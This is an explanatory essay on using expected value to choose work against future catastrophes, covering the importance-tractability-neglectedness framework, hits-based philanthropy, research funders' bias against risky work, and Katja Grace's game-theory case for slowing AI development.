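# Expected value and moral urgency in choosing how to respond to large future threats

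## What does it mean to choose work on future catastrophes by expected value?

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Economists and philosophers use it to compare risky choices. Some philosophers and charities also use it to decide which of the largest threats to humanity deserve a person's career or a foundation's money. People who choose this way estimate how likely an effort is to succeed, multiply that by the good that success would do, and choose the work for which the product is largest.

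Much of this work aims to prevent an existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys most of its potential. Extinction is the clearest example. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) also includes cases where civilisation survives but stagnates permanently, or reaches its full technological powers in a badly flawed form that it can never repair. Other work aims for a trajectory change, a lasting change in how well the long-run future goes, whether or not extinction is at stake.

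Suppose a charity can fund only one of two projects. The first has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000, or 900 lives. The second has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a disaster that would kill 10 million people, so its expected value is 0.001 × 10,000,000, or 10,000 lives. The second project is a long shot, meaning that it will probably fail but would do great good if it succeeded. Even so, its expected value is about eleven times as high as the first project's. The first project would have the higher expected value only if the second's chance of success were below about 1 in 11,000.

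The 1 in 1,000 has to be the project's marginal effect, meaning how much it raises the chance of averting the disaster, given what others do. If other people's work already gives a 30% chance, and the project raises this to 30.1%, only the added 0.1 percentage points count as the project's effect.

Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, describes ranking options by expected value as the standard view in normative decision theory and sets out two usual arguments for it. The first is that as a series of independent gambles grows, it becomes almost certain that a person who maximises expected value will do better than a person who follows some other rule. The second is a proof, from axioms about consistent preferences, that anyone who obeys the axioms chooses as if maximising the expectation of some measure of value. The long-run argument fits badly with an attempt to prevent extinction,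 which nobody can repeat a thousand times. Tarsney doubts that reason requires what decision theorists call fanaticism, which is giving up a probable good for a minute chance of an astronomical one.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Hardly anyone can say directly how much good an extra year of work on pandemics would do. The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework splits that quantity into parts that are easier to guess. It comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. According to the EA Forum, the movement's online discussion board, Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the foundation Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours went on to use. It defines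 each factor as a ratio:

- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three factors gives the good done per extra person or dollar. Both percentages cancel because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator.

Suppose the world spends $100 million a year on a disease, and a complete solution would save 1 million lives. Solving each percentage point of the problem would then save 10,000 lives. Suppose also that doubling the spending would solve 10% of the problem, or roughly a tenth of a percentage point for every 1% increase in spending. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it would save about 10,000 × 0.1 × 1 = 1,000 lives. If doubling the spending on a second disease would solve only 0.01% of the problem, the same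 $1 million would save about one life. The second disease would therefore be a much lower priority, even if it killed as many people and received as little funding as the first.

80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* scores these factors in points, with two points for every factor of ten. It calls tractability "solvability". A problem scores 6 on solvability if doubling the effort would solve 10% of it, and 0 if doubling the effort would solve 0.01%. The charity is reasonably confident in a ranking when the totals differ by 4 or more, so a 6-point gap in solvability decides the ranking unless the harder problem scores enough higher on other factors to offset it, for instance by being a thousand times bigger.

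Ageing, for example, accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide, and only a tiny number of institutes study how to prevent its causes. But many scientists think the problem is very hard. 80,000 Hours treats this as a major reason not to work on it now, though it allows that the problem's size and neglect might outweigh the difficulty. In the charity's popular guide, *Want to do good?*, tractability depends on whether there is a well-evidenced way to make progress, a promising one that somebody could test, or a small but realistic chance of a massive impact. If none of these exists, "it's probably best to find something else."

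That last question matters because risky work can score as high as safe work under this framework. A 10% chance of solving a whole problem scores the same as the certainty of solving a tenth of it.

The essay *Against neglectedness* argues that the middle terms are unnecessary because they cancel, and that tractability is undefined for a problem nobody yet works on, since any effort would be an infinite percentage increase. The terms do cancel, but splitting up the estimate is meant to replace one impossible guess with several difficult ones. The second objection is more of a problem for anyone proposing a new cause. To avoid it, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise. This keeps the percentage increase finite, but the tractability of an untried cause is still a guess.

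### Why the long-run future dominates the sums

The importance of a problem depends on whose lives we count. *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025) roughly defines longtermism as the view that making the distant future go better is among the most important moral tasks of the present. If future generations count equally, their interests far outweigh everything else.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, holds roughly 10¹³ stars. If advanced computers around each star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or 10²⁹ a second. With biological humans only, the loss would still exceed 10¹³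 lives a second. Bostrom concluded that reducing the risk of never settling the supercluster matters more than speeding up technology to settle it sooner. Because galaxies last for billions of years, cutting that risk by a single percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

The 2013 article applies the same reasoning to small reductions in risk. If a billion people at a time can live on Earth for another billion years, and each lives about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ more lives. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then have an expected value of a hundred million (10⁸) lives.

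Bostrom's best-known figure uses a larger estimate, 10⁵² lives, for a civilisation that spreads through space and runs minds on computers. If that estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, the expected number of lives is 10⁵⁰. Reducing existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³⁰ lives in expectation. The article gives the answer as a hundred billion times a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ and too small by a factor of ten billion. Tarsney quotes the sentence with the smaller figure, as do Tarsney and Thomas (2020) in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. Correcting the error strengthens Bostrom's conclusion.

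Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, try to answer the suspicion that numbers like these make the whole case rest on science fiction. They repeat the calculation with three estimates of how many people the future will hold: 10²⁴, 10¹⁸, and a restricted 10¹⁴ that leaves out both space settlement and digital minds. Their benchmark is distributing malaria bednets, which saves a life for around $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They compare this with options including the search for undiscovered asteroids more than 10 km across. The chance that one hits in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. They assume a 1% chance that the impact would cause extinction, and that warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. Finding the remaining asteroids would cost up to $1.2 billion. Each $100 therefore lowers the risk of extinction by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the value of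 that reduction depends on how many lives are at stake.

| Expected lives saved or added per $100 | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets (near-term effects only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Asteroid detection | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Pandemic preparedness | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Safety of advanced AI | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

On the restricted estimate, bednets beat asteroid detection easily and pandemic work narrowly. Those two interventions are better measured than AI safety, but they need a big future to come out ahead. AI safety beats bednets even on the restricted estimate, but Greaves and MacAskill concede that no hard quantitative evidence supports its figure, which rests on their judgement that $1 billion would avert at least 1% of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen.

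Some actions may have effects that don't fade with time, because, as Greaves and MacAskill argue, some conditions last once the world enters them, and a person may be able to change the odds between them. Extinction is one such condition, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Their example of a trajectory change is an authoritarian state that uses superintelligent AI to make its rule permanent, over a population that might be enormous.

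The calculations also assume that value adds up across lives. Tarsney and Thomas imagine 10 billion people at a welfare level of 1. One option raises them all to 2, and another creates some number of new people at 1.5. Judged by total welfare, the second option is better if it creates enough people, but judged by average welfare, the first is better however many the second creates. They argue that the two approaches converge once one counts all the creatures the choice doesn't affect, including past animals. Someone who cares only about people who exist or will exist anyway may see extinction mainly as the loss of about 40 years from each living person, which Bostrom calls a very large disaster but one comparable with poverty and disease. There are also factual doubts about whether anyone can tell if an action will make the far future better or worse, a problem philosophers call cluelessness,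 and about whether we live in a "time of perils" after which the risk will fall.

### What "hopeless" can mean

People call an effort hopeless for several reasons, and expected value does not treat them alike.

Some catastrophes cannot be prevented. Bostrom mentions the possibility of a vacuum collapse that began in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and could reach us at any moment. Trying to stop it would have zero expected value, because there is no chance of success.

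Other efforts are extremely unlikely to succeed. Many people would say this of the 1 in 1,000 project above, but its expected value was higher than the safe project's. A low chance of success reduces an effort's expected value only in proportion, so a large enough benefit makes up for it.

Some efforts barely affect the outcome, however likely that outcome is. Governments and large foundations already pursue the mass immunisation of children, so one more donor will hardly change the result, though the work may go very well. The physicist David MacKay calculated that if nobody in Britain ever left a phone charger plugged in again, the country would save at most 0.01% of its personal power use, an example that 80,000 Hours repeats. A campaign against idle chargers could therefore succeed completely and have almost no effect on the climate.

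Poor odds and a negligible marginal effect are easy to confuse. A cause with a 1% chance of success may respond well to effort, and raising that chance to 2% adds as much expected value as raising another cause's chance from 50% to 51%. Conversely, the tiny number in Bostrom's calculation is the amount by which some effort reduces existential risk. The calculation does not suppose that humanity is probably doomed, and typical estimates at the time put the risk for this century at 10–20%. A low tractability score does not show whether a cause has poor odds or whether effort would barely change them.

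### The objection

The philosopher Crary (2024) charges effective altruists with neglecting justice movements' coordinated efforts to change harmful social structures, or dismissing them as "ineffective", and says that effective altruists lack the resources to make that judgement. The same complaint applies to work on the long-run future. 80,000 Hours admits that tractability is typically the hardest factor to score. For malaria or HIV, analysts can look at what past spending achieved. For anything new they rely on judgement, and an attempt to change the course of the future is new almost by definition. A careful person gives it a low score, which reduces the cause's overall rating by a factor of a thousand, and the cause is dropped before anybody has worked out what a serious attempt would involve. Judging the work by what one additional person would achieve makes this worse, because the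 next recruit looks useless when a movement or a treaty may need thousands of people before it achieves anything.

The critic can grant the defender's claim that the future is so large that even a faint chance of improving it outweighs any ordinary good. Every cause that bears on humanity's survival has an enormous importance score, so importance does little to separate them, and the guess about tractability decides which ones people work on. Davidmanheim (2025) reasons this way in the EA Forum post *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?*, accepting that improving the long-run future is important and more neglected than reducing existential risk, but ranking it lower because long-term trajectories are complex and nobody has found robust ways to influence them.

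People can also rule out ambitious options before anyone estimates their expected value. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed people who feared that someone would build a machine able to annihilate humanity, and had to argue that trying to avert the building of such machines was "worthy of at least consideration". Matuschak, in a set of notes on that essay under the same title, points out a contrast in ambition. People set out to create something like a god, but when somebody proposes slowing them down, the reply is that coordinating people seems hard. This suggests that people can quickly move from thinking an option is hard to thinking it isn't worth estimating, though it doesn't prove that expected-value reasoning was the cause, since people also dismiss ideas from habit or embarrassment.

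The objection also has a moral side, which would hold even if every estimate were perfect. Bostrom warns that altruism is too scarce to "fritter away" on projects that feel good and achieve little, which is how an investor thinks about capital. A critic may say that people who foresee a threat to everyone alive, and to everyone who might come after, have a duty to respond, as someone standing on the bank has a duty to a drowning child, even if their money would do more good elsewhere. Ranking causes by expected value leaves nobody with a duty toward those that fall below the cutoff. Greaves and MacAskill themselves separate the claim about which options are best from the claim about what people ought to do, and argue for the second separately. The critic holds that a person could get every number right, choose the highest-ranked cause, and still do wrong by turning away from the threat.

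## Does expected value reasoning tell people to avoid long shots?

Expected value reasoning does not reject a project merely because it will probably fail, as the example of the 1 in 1,000 attempt to avert a disaster showed. If people who reason this way avoid ambitious work, the problem is in how they apply the theory, for instance in the probabilities they guess or in what their employers reward.

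### Hits-based giving

One of the clearest defences of funding projects that will probably fail is "Hits-based giving", a 2016 essay by Holden Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that tries to choose its grants by expected value. Karnofsky compared two grants of $1 million, one certain to prevent 500 premature deaths and the other with a 90% chance of achieving nothing and a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He called them equally promising, and said the foundation would support work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

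Karnofsky suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails. Venture capitalists expect a few enormous successes to pay for many losses, and he thought giving might work the same way. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution, which is commonly credited with saving over a billion lives. Katharine McCormick was reportedly the sole funder of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. A donor with one such success and a long list of failures would still have done very well per dollar. But these examples were picked after they had succeeded. Karnofsky acknowledged this in a footnote and replied that the donors would probably have appeared on a fairly short list of prominent philanthropists even before their famous gifts. That makes the examples less of a fluke, but it doesn't show how many failures there were for each success.

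A funder looking for hits has to give up several things that careful donors usually want. Good evidence takes sustained and well-funded effort, so a funder that insists on it will mostly back ideas that others have already explored. Deferring to experts can also rule out hits, because changing expert opinion on an important subject would itself be one. Karnofsky would have worried if no expert agreed with the foundation, but he was willing to side with some experts against others. He also stopped expecting to justify every grant fully in writing, because he feared that staff would think ahead to the public write-up and avoid anything too complicated to explain.

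This approach makes it hard for outsiders to tell a well-judged gamble from a foolish one. Karnofsky admitted that the foundation ran a real risk of being overconfident and underinformed. His safeguards were deep study of each field, openness about doubts, attention to the worst plausible outcome, and a refusal to deceive or coerce anyone. He also thought that goals often prove far more achievable than they first appear, so some that seemed nearly impossible were worth pursuing.

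Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its current account of the policy, *Hits-Based Giving*, lists some results. From 2017 the foundation funded David Baker's laboratory when traditional funders were reluctant to support its plan to design proteins with machine learning. Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The foundation was also the first major funder of the "Yes in my backyard" (YIMBY) movement, which campaigns for looser limits on house-building and has since won large zoning reforms in California and New York City. It also paid for campaigns that got more than 2,700 companies to promise to stop using eggs from caged hens.

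By contrast, its funding for gene drives, a genetic technique that might suppress malaria, has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. After COVID-19 it supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but most of the proposed government funding never came through. Some of its science projects stalled, and many others finished without advancing their field much. The page gives no overall hit rate. An early response on the EA Forum, *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, proposed a study to find one. Outsiders would need that rate to judge whether the hits justify the misses.

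The foundation now sounds more cautious than Karnofsky did. It suspects that its estimates are too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to prefer lower-risk grants even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. It also declines to fund a project if it isn't sure what success would look like.

### The case for more ambitious careers

80,000 Hours' *Be more ambitious* extends the argument to career choice. It argues that most people would take a guaranteed $10 million over a 20% chance of $100 million, because the first few million would change their lives and the rest would matter much less. Lives saved don't lose value in this way, so long shots make more sense for helping others than for helping oneself.

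The charity adds that in research and entrepreneurship a few people have much of the total impact, so the value of entering such a field depends heavily on how well things could go. Someone who aims high also learns whether the best outcome is achievable, and can usually switch to something else if it isn't. Because most people and institutions avoid risk, there may also be less competition for the most ambitious projects. For example, a non-profit with a $100 million budget is harder to found than one with a $10 million budget, but perhaps not ten times harder.

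All of this applies only to gains. 80,000 Hours tells readers first to drop or modify any option that might do serious harm or stop them from trying again, and then to pick the one with the best upside. In work on catastrophic risks, the first step could rule out many options, because an attempt to redirect a dangerous technology or change how governments behave may well have a serious downside. A person who follows the advice strictly might discard the most ambitious plans before comparing their upsides.

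People can also be too ambitious. In one survey, more than 75% of players in the top division of American college basketball expected to turn professional, and about 2% did. 80,000 Hours believes people trying to do good more often make the opposite mistake, but it presents this as an impression. It also concedes that an option with a spectacular upside will usually look worse on closer inspection.

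### Portfolios of improbable projects

Suppose a foundation funds twenty projects whose outcomes are independent, each with a 5% chance of success. The chance that all twenty fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Most people would feel better about the portfolio than about any project in it. Yet grouping the projects doesn't change their expected value, since the foundation can expect one success on average whether it considers them singly or together. The portfolio is less likely to fail completely than any single project is, which helps anyone who has to answer for the results.

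This comfort depends on the projects being independent, and efforts against a single catastrophe often aren't. Suppose none of the twenty can work unless the major governments cooperate. There is a 10% chance that they will, and if they do, each project has an even chance of success. Each project still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 10%.

| Twenty projects with a 5% chance each | Independent | All dependent on one condition |
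|---|---|---|
| Expected number of successes | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one success | 64% | 10% |
| Amount the twentieth project adds to that chance | 1.9 percentage points | 0.00001 percentage points |

If the projects address separate problems, such as malaria and housing, a second success adds as much value as the first, so the shared condition does not lower the foundation's expected impact. If they all aim to prevent the same catastrophe and one success is enough, a second adds nothing. The foundation should then look for a project that could work without government cooperation, even if that project's own chance of success is below 5%. Coefficient Giving already does something similar. In its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says that Coefficient Giving has no single theory of how to make advanced AI go well, and spreads its funding across work that seems useful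 in many different futures.

No one can retry a failed attempt to prevent extinction, whereas a venture fund can back twenty more companies after its first twenty fail. People can repeat only some of the steps, as when campaigners who lose a vote on a treaty try again. The portfolio argument therefore suits a foundation with many unrelated grants much better than a generation facing one threat. For that generation, the case for the long shot has to rest on the expected value of a single attempt.

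### Why practice may drift towards safe work

80,000 Hours describes a government official who can fund programmes with a 10% chance of an extraordinary result, such as speeding up vaccines in a pandemic. There is a 59% chance that five in a row will fail, and the official will probably lose the job if they do. If one succeeds, the official may get some praise or a modest raise. An official who correctly calculated the public benefit of each programme could therefore still have good personal reasons to fund a safer one.

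Researchers are in a similar position. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Franzoni and Veugelers, 2025) reviews a study of papers that proposed unexplored chemical relationships. These papers had a better chance of high impact, but they failed so often that safer work offered the scientist a higher expected reward. Another study found that papers with unusual combinations of sources received more citations on average but took longer to become highly cited. A university that judges its staff on the last few years of citations will undervalue such papers, as will a funder that must show results before the next budget. People also tend to want high confidence before they persist with something difficult.

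Tractability scores add a further difficulty because funders seldom find out whether the scores were right. Coefficient Giving checks its own guesses more than most funders do. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that by March 2022 staff had attached 2,850 predictions to grants and had marked 743 of them true or false. Overall, things that staff thought 60% likely happened roughly 60% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence. Little more than half of these came true, but there were only eight of them. Staff were much worse at predicting which events would happen. They scored 0.217 on a scale where 0 is perfect and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

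Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes to make, and the person who made a forecast usually also marked it. They dealt with matters such as whether a group would hire staff on time, and half looked no more than two years ahead. More importantly for the objection, the foundation recorded them only after it had approved a grant. If it rates a cause too highly, disappointing results may eventually reveal the mistake. If it rates a cause too low, it makes no grant and gets no results, so the mistake can last indefinitely. (Whether the neglect also makes the cause fail is a separate question.)

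### Evidence from research funding

Scientists have long complained that grant reviewers punish risk, and several studies have tested this. In *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 150 research proposals to 142 reviewers from a medical faculty, which produced 2,130 evaluations. When a proposal was one standard deviation more novel, its expected rank fell by 4.5 percentile points. Highly novel proposals accounted for most of the effect.

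The penalty can also appear after the first scoring. Franzoni and Veugelers describe ten years of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a private funder, where individual reviewers gave novel and conventional proposals similar scores. But when panels met to choose winners, novel proposals were 1.5 to 2 percentage points less likely to be funded than others with the same score. The average success rate was 21.4%. Even the European Research Council, which the European Union set up to fund high-risk research, was less likely to choose applicants with a record of highly novel work. Early-career applicants it rejected then did less of that work.

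Novelty and risk are different things, however. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, tried to measure risk itself in 103,164 grant cycles at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2015. They asked whether the NIH renewed each grant, and compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth after adjusting for differences between investigators, institutions and grants. They measured risk in four ways:

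- When they counted extreme results, both breakthroughs and flops, the riskiest grants had a renewal rate 9.5 percentage points lower.
- When they measured how far the work displaced earlier research, the gap was 11.1 points.
- When they measured how far investigators had moved from their own previous work, it was 6.9 points.
- When they measured how far the work differed from what others in the field were studying, it was 4.0 points.

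Novel grants, by contrast, had a higher renewal rate in these data, so the results don't simply confirm the studies of novelty. Azoulay and Greenblatt also inferred risk from how the first round of work turned out. Reviewers may be right to demand more of a line of research that produces flops, and Azoulay and Greenblatt allow that some of the penalty is justified. But when the NIH renewed risky grants, later patents cited the resulting papers more often than papers from safer grants. One would expect this if reviewers had held the risky grants to a higher standard than their benefits warranted.

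Funders can encourage bolder work. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute began supporting between 1993 and 1995 with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. The institute tolerates early failure, and its scientists produced more hits and more flops. The institute also gives longer grants and chooses people differently, so tolerance may not be the whole explanation.

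None of these studies tested expected value reasoning. Reviewers typically gave each proposal an overall score, and nobody asked them to multiply its chance of success by the value of success. A single score mixes risk with return and can hide a reviewer's dislike of risk, so Bento (2025), in *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, registered a field experiment to examine this problem. The studies therefore show that expert institutions lean towards safe work, but not that expected value reasoning causes them to.

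Coefficient Giving is a more direct test, and its record is mixed. In 2019 it identified lead poisoning as a possible cause to fund, but it was slow to act, partly because it decided to wait for more data. Its co-founder Cari Tuna regrets the delay in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview by Stanford University's centre on philanthropy (Stanford PACS). Berger's letter says that growth brings a natural, and partly appropriate, temptation to be cautious.

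By contrast, Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety and security rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on track to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. One grant of $160 million went to a new organisation for research on aligning AI with human intentions. Larger grants aren't necessarily riskier, since the field is far better established than when the foundation entered it in 2015, but the increase is hard to reconcile with a general retreat from speculative work.

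### Whether the method is to blame

A defender of expected value reasoning can say that every mistake described here is also a mistake by the standard of expected value, and that both the official and the panel should calculate better. The official who funds the dull programme has put their own career ahead of the public benefit, and the panel that marks down a risky proposal has given too little weight to what it might achieve.

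This is a good reply to someone who thinks the theory is false, but a critic may accept the theory and still object to telling people to choose by it. A hospital has a reason to change an accurate dosage chart if nurses keep misreading it in the same direction. Similarly, if people who try to maximise expected value predictably undervalue ambitious work, that counts against using expected value reasoning as a method, even if someone who calculated perfectly would not make this error.

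The critic still has to show that the method encourages the error. Fear for one's career doesn't come from expected value reasoning, and stating the chance of success and the pay-off separately would probably show when a grant panel is being too cautious. The tractability score is harder to defend, because a low guess directs money away from the causes whose scores most need checking.

Berger, writing in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, says the foundation now gives tractability less weight than importance and neglectedness, because opportunities open and close unexpectedly and causes it had thought intractable made surprising progress. Tuna defends the criterion more strongly. She points out that some problems are neglected because they are hard, and says tractability helps distinguish a speculative bet from a leap of faith. Ignoring it would bring back the waste that the framework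 was meant to prevent.

An organisation that reasons by expected value can use a small grant to check a doubtful low score before writing off a cause. The foundation made its first small grants to housing campaigners after early reformers had repeatedly failed to loosen zoning rules. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first cohort had five fellows, later ones had around a hundred, and the programme reports that over 80% of its alumni now work in the field. The foundation chose to publicise these successes, and they don't show that most neglected causes would respond in the same way.

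## Can writing off a cause as hopeless help to make it so?

A foundation that rates a cause too low may never discover its mistake, and the low rating may also harm the cause. Some efforts work only if many people join, and people decide whether to join partly based on whether they expect the effort to work. A forecast of failure can therefore discourage people from joining and help cause the failure.

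Suppose a campaign to prevent some catastrophe could draw on 1,000 people, each of whom will join if they think the chance of success is at least 10%. The campaign has a 40% chance of success if at least 500 people join, and none otherwise. If everyone expects the others to stay away, each person puts the chance at zero and stays away too. If everyone expects the others to join, each puts it at 40% and joins. Either expectation comes true, even though the catastrophe, the people and the difficulty of the task are the same.

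A little pessimism is enough to make the campaign fail. People will join if they see at least a 25% chance of reaching 500 members, since 0.25 × 40% is 10%. If an analyst whom everyone trusts put that chance at 20%, the overall chance of success would appear to be 8%, so nobody would join and the campaign would fail. If the analyst instead said 30%, the overall chance would appear to be 12%, all 1,000 people would join, and the real chance of success would be 40%. Even the 20% forecast was too optimistic, because it left the campaign with no chance. But anyone looking back would see that the analyst had predicted probable failure and the campaign had failed, and would think the analyst had judged well.

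Working out their marginal effect does not help these people. A person who takes the others' choices as fixed makes a difference only if exactly 499 others join, so if nobody else is joining, that person's effect is zero. Tractability scores have the same weakness, because the same cause can look hopeless or highly tractable depending on how many people have already started. If 100 people are at work, doubling the effort brings the campaign to 200 and solves nothing, but if 250 are at work, doubling it creates a 40% chance of success.

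A defender of expected value will answer that this calculation is incomplete because an action's consequences include its effects on what other people do. An organiser with a 5% chance of bringing in everyone else adds two percentage points to the chance of success, even if the organiser's own labour would achieve little. The analyst's forecast is also an action, so a full calculation would include the loss of the volunteers it drives away.

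This is correct as a point about the theory, but it is only useful to people who can estimate their influence. Sometimes they can. A union ballots its members before a strike, and a campaign can ask for conditional pledges, in which people promise to join if 499 others do. Signers don't have to act if the campaign falls short, and the number of pledges shows how many people are willing. Influence is much harder to estimate when people keep quiet because they think they are alone, since each of them mistakes the others' silence for unwillingness and stays silent too.

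Many pessimistic forecasts do not affect the outcome. An asteroid's path does not depend on what anyone believes about it, and a campaign that needs 1,500 people will fail if it has only 1,000, however hopeful they are. Someone who blames pessimism for a failure therefore has to show that enough people would otherwise have acted and that their action would have had a real chance of working.

### Grace's case for slowing down AI

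The argument over slowing AI development depends on both points. In her 2022 essay, Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, wrote that people treated a huge obstacle in technical research as a reason for a huge effort, but treated one in politics as a reason to drop the subject. Her strongest claim was that nobody should hold the two kinds of project to such different standards of ambition. She thought that if the founders of AI safety had approached technical work in 2005 the way people approached politics, they would have noticed the obstacles and given up.

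Grace's first guess was that people should probably attempt a slowdown, but she did not argue that it would succeed. She said she was undecided about particular measures and knew only her own part of the field. She used "slowdown" broadly, to cover cutting general AI funding, moving researchers to safer projects, and halting some kinds of work until there was strong confidence in their safety.

She suspected that people rejected the idea quickly because they pictured either terrorism or a utopian world government, when it could mean persuading laboratories to agree on when to pause. She also noticed that people treated limited measures as worthless, dismissing a delay because it could not last forever or a rule because it would miss some dangerous projects. Yet even a one-year delay would give everyone more time to work on the problem, and public opinion might shift enough in that time to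 allow a longer delay. On this view, a small success can raise the chance of a larger one, and a forecaster who judges each measure by itself will miss this effect.

To show that restraint is common, Grace listed valuable technologies that people had slowed out of concern for safety or ethics. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and fracking. Geneticists organised a moratorium on some early experiments with recombinant DNA, then agreed on guidelines prohibiting certain kinds. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, which kills about 500,000 people a year. Without any explicit agreement between them, many countries have avoided human cloning and editing babies' genes, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited babies' genes. Some valuable inventions are delayed even when nobody opposes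 them. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases show that restraint has happened before, but they are weaker evidence that people could restrain AI. Grace chose cases where restraint had happened, and in some of them it may have done harm, as the ban on vaccine trials probably did. A country that refuses to clone people also has little reason to fear conquest by one that does, whereas many people believe that whoever builds the most powerful AI will dominate everyone else, which makes restraint look naive.

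Grace replied that people often coordinate without a treaty. Hardly anyone eats sand, because nearly everyone can see it is a bad idea. Hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, though many find it beautiful, because others would think it odd. If powerful AI is likely to kill the people who build it, good information might be enough to stop most would-be builders. But this depends on how likely disaster is and what a builder stands to gain if it doesn't happen.

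### When racing stops paying

Grace explored that question with three simple games for two players, each of whom either builds or abstains. In the arms race, a player loses 1 unit by building, and a player who builds while the other abstains takes everything the other has, worth 10 units. In what she called the suicide race, both players lose 10 units if either builds, and each builder loses 1 more. The third game combines the two: if either player builds, there is some chance that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the arms race payoffs apply.

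Call the chance of destruction *q*. A player who builds alone gets 10 − 1 = 9 if the world survives and −10 − 1 = −11 if it doesn't. The expected payoff is 9(1 − *q*) − 11*q*, or 9 − 20*q*. If both build, neither can take anything from the other, so each gets −1 or −11, for an expected payoff of −1 − 10*q*. A player who abstains while the other builds loses 10 whether or not the world survives.

| One player's expected payoff | No risk (arms race) | 50% risk | Certain destruction | Any risk *q* |
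|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Builds alone | 9 | −1 | −11 | 9 − 20*q* |
| Abstains while the other builds | −10 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 | −1 − 10*q* |

If the rival abstains, building is better only when 9 − 20*q* is above zero, which means a risk below 45%. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10*q* is above −10, which means a risk below 90%. So when the risk is under 45%, each player does best to build regardless of what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither built. When it is over 90%, each does best to abstain. Between 45% and 90%, the players are in the same position as the 1,000 volunteers. Each does best to copy the other, so mutual restraint and a race are both self-sustaining.

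In that middle range, the choice depends on the probability *p* that the rival will abstain. Abstaining has an expected payoff of −10(1 − *p*), and building has one of *p*(9 − 20*q*) + (1 − *p*)(−1 − 10*q*). Abstaining is better when *p* is greater than 0.9/*q* − 1. With a 50% risk of destruction, a player should abstain only if at least 80% sure that the other will too. The required confidence falls to 50% when the risk is 60%, and to 20% when the risk is 75%. Two players who face a 50% risk and are each 70% sure of the other will therefore both build, and each can expect to lose 6 units. If each had been 85% sure, both would have abstained and lost nothing. A commentator who persuades the players that coordination is unrealistic can lower their confidence enough to cause the race, and can then cite the race as proof.

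Grace made up these payoffs, and the results are sensitive to the one for destruction, which in her game is no worse for a player than losing the race. If destruction meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the expected payoff from building alone would be 9 − 110*q*, which becomes negative above a risk of about 8%. The upper limit would stay at 90%, because once the rival builds, the world faces the same risk whether or not the other player also builds. Grace reported that the median machine-learning researcher in a survey gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction. With her original payoffs, players who believed that figure should race. With the larger loss, they would be close to the point where it makes sense to copy the other side.

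Someone who favours racing may object that it matters who wins, because a careful builder would take more precautions or use the power better. Grace tried to allow for this in a more detailed model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI built without adequate safety has a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts everything into speed and is more likely to make bad choices after winning. A player who puts everything into safety gives up a 50% chance of winning the race, but this is still the player's best choice in the model, because half of its safety work also protects the rival's AI.

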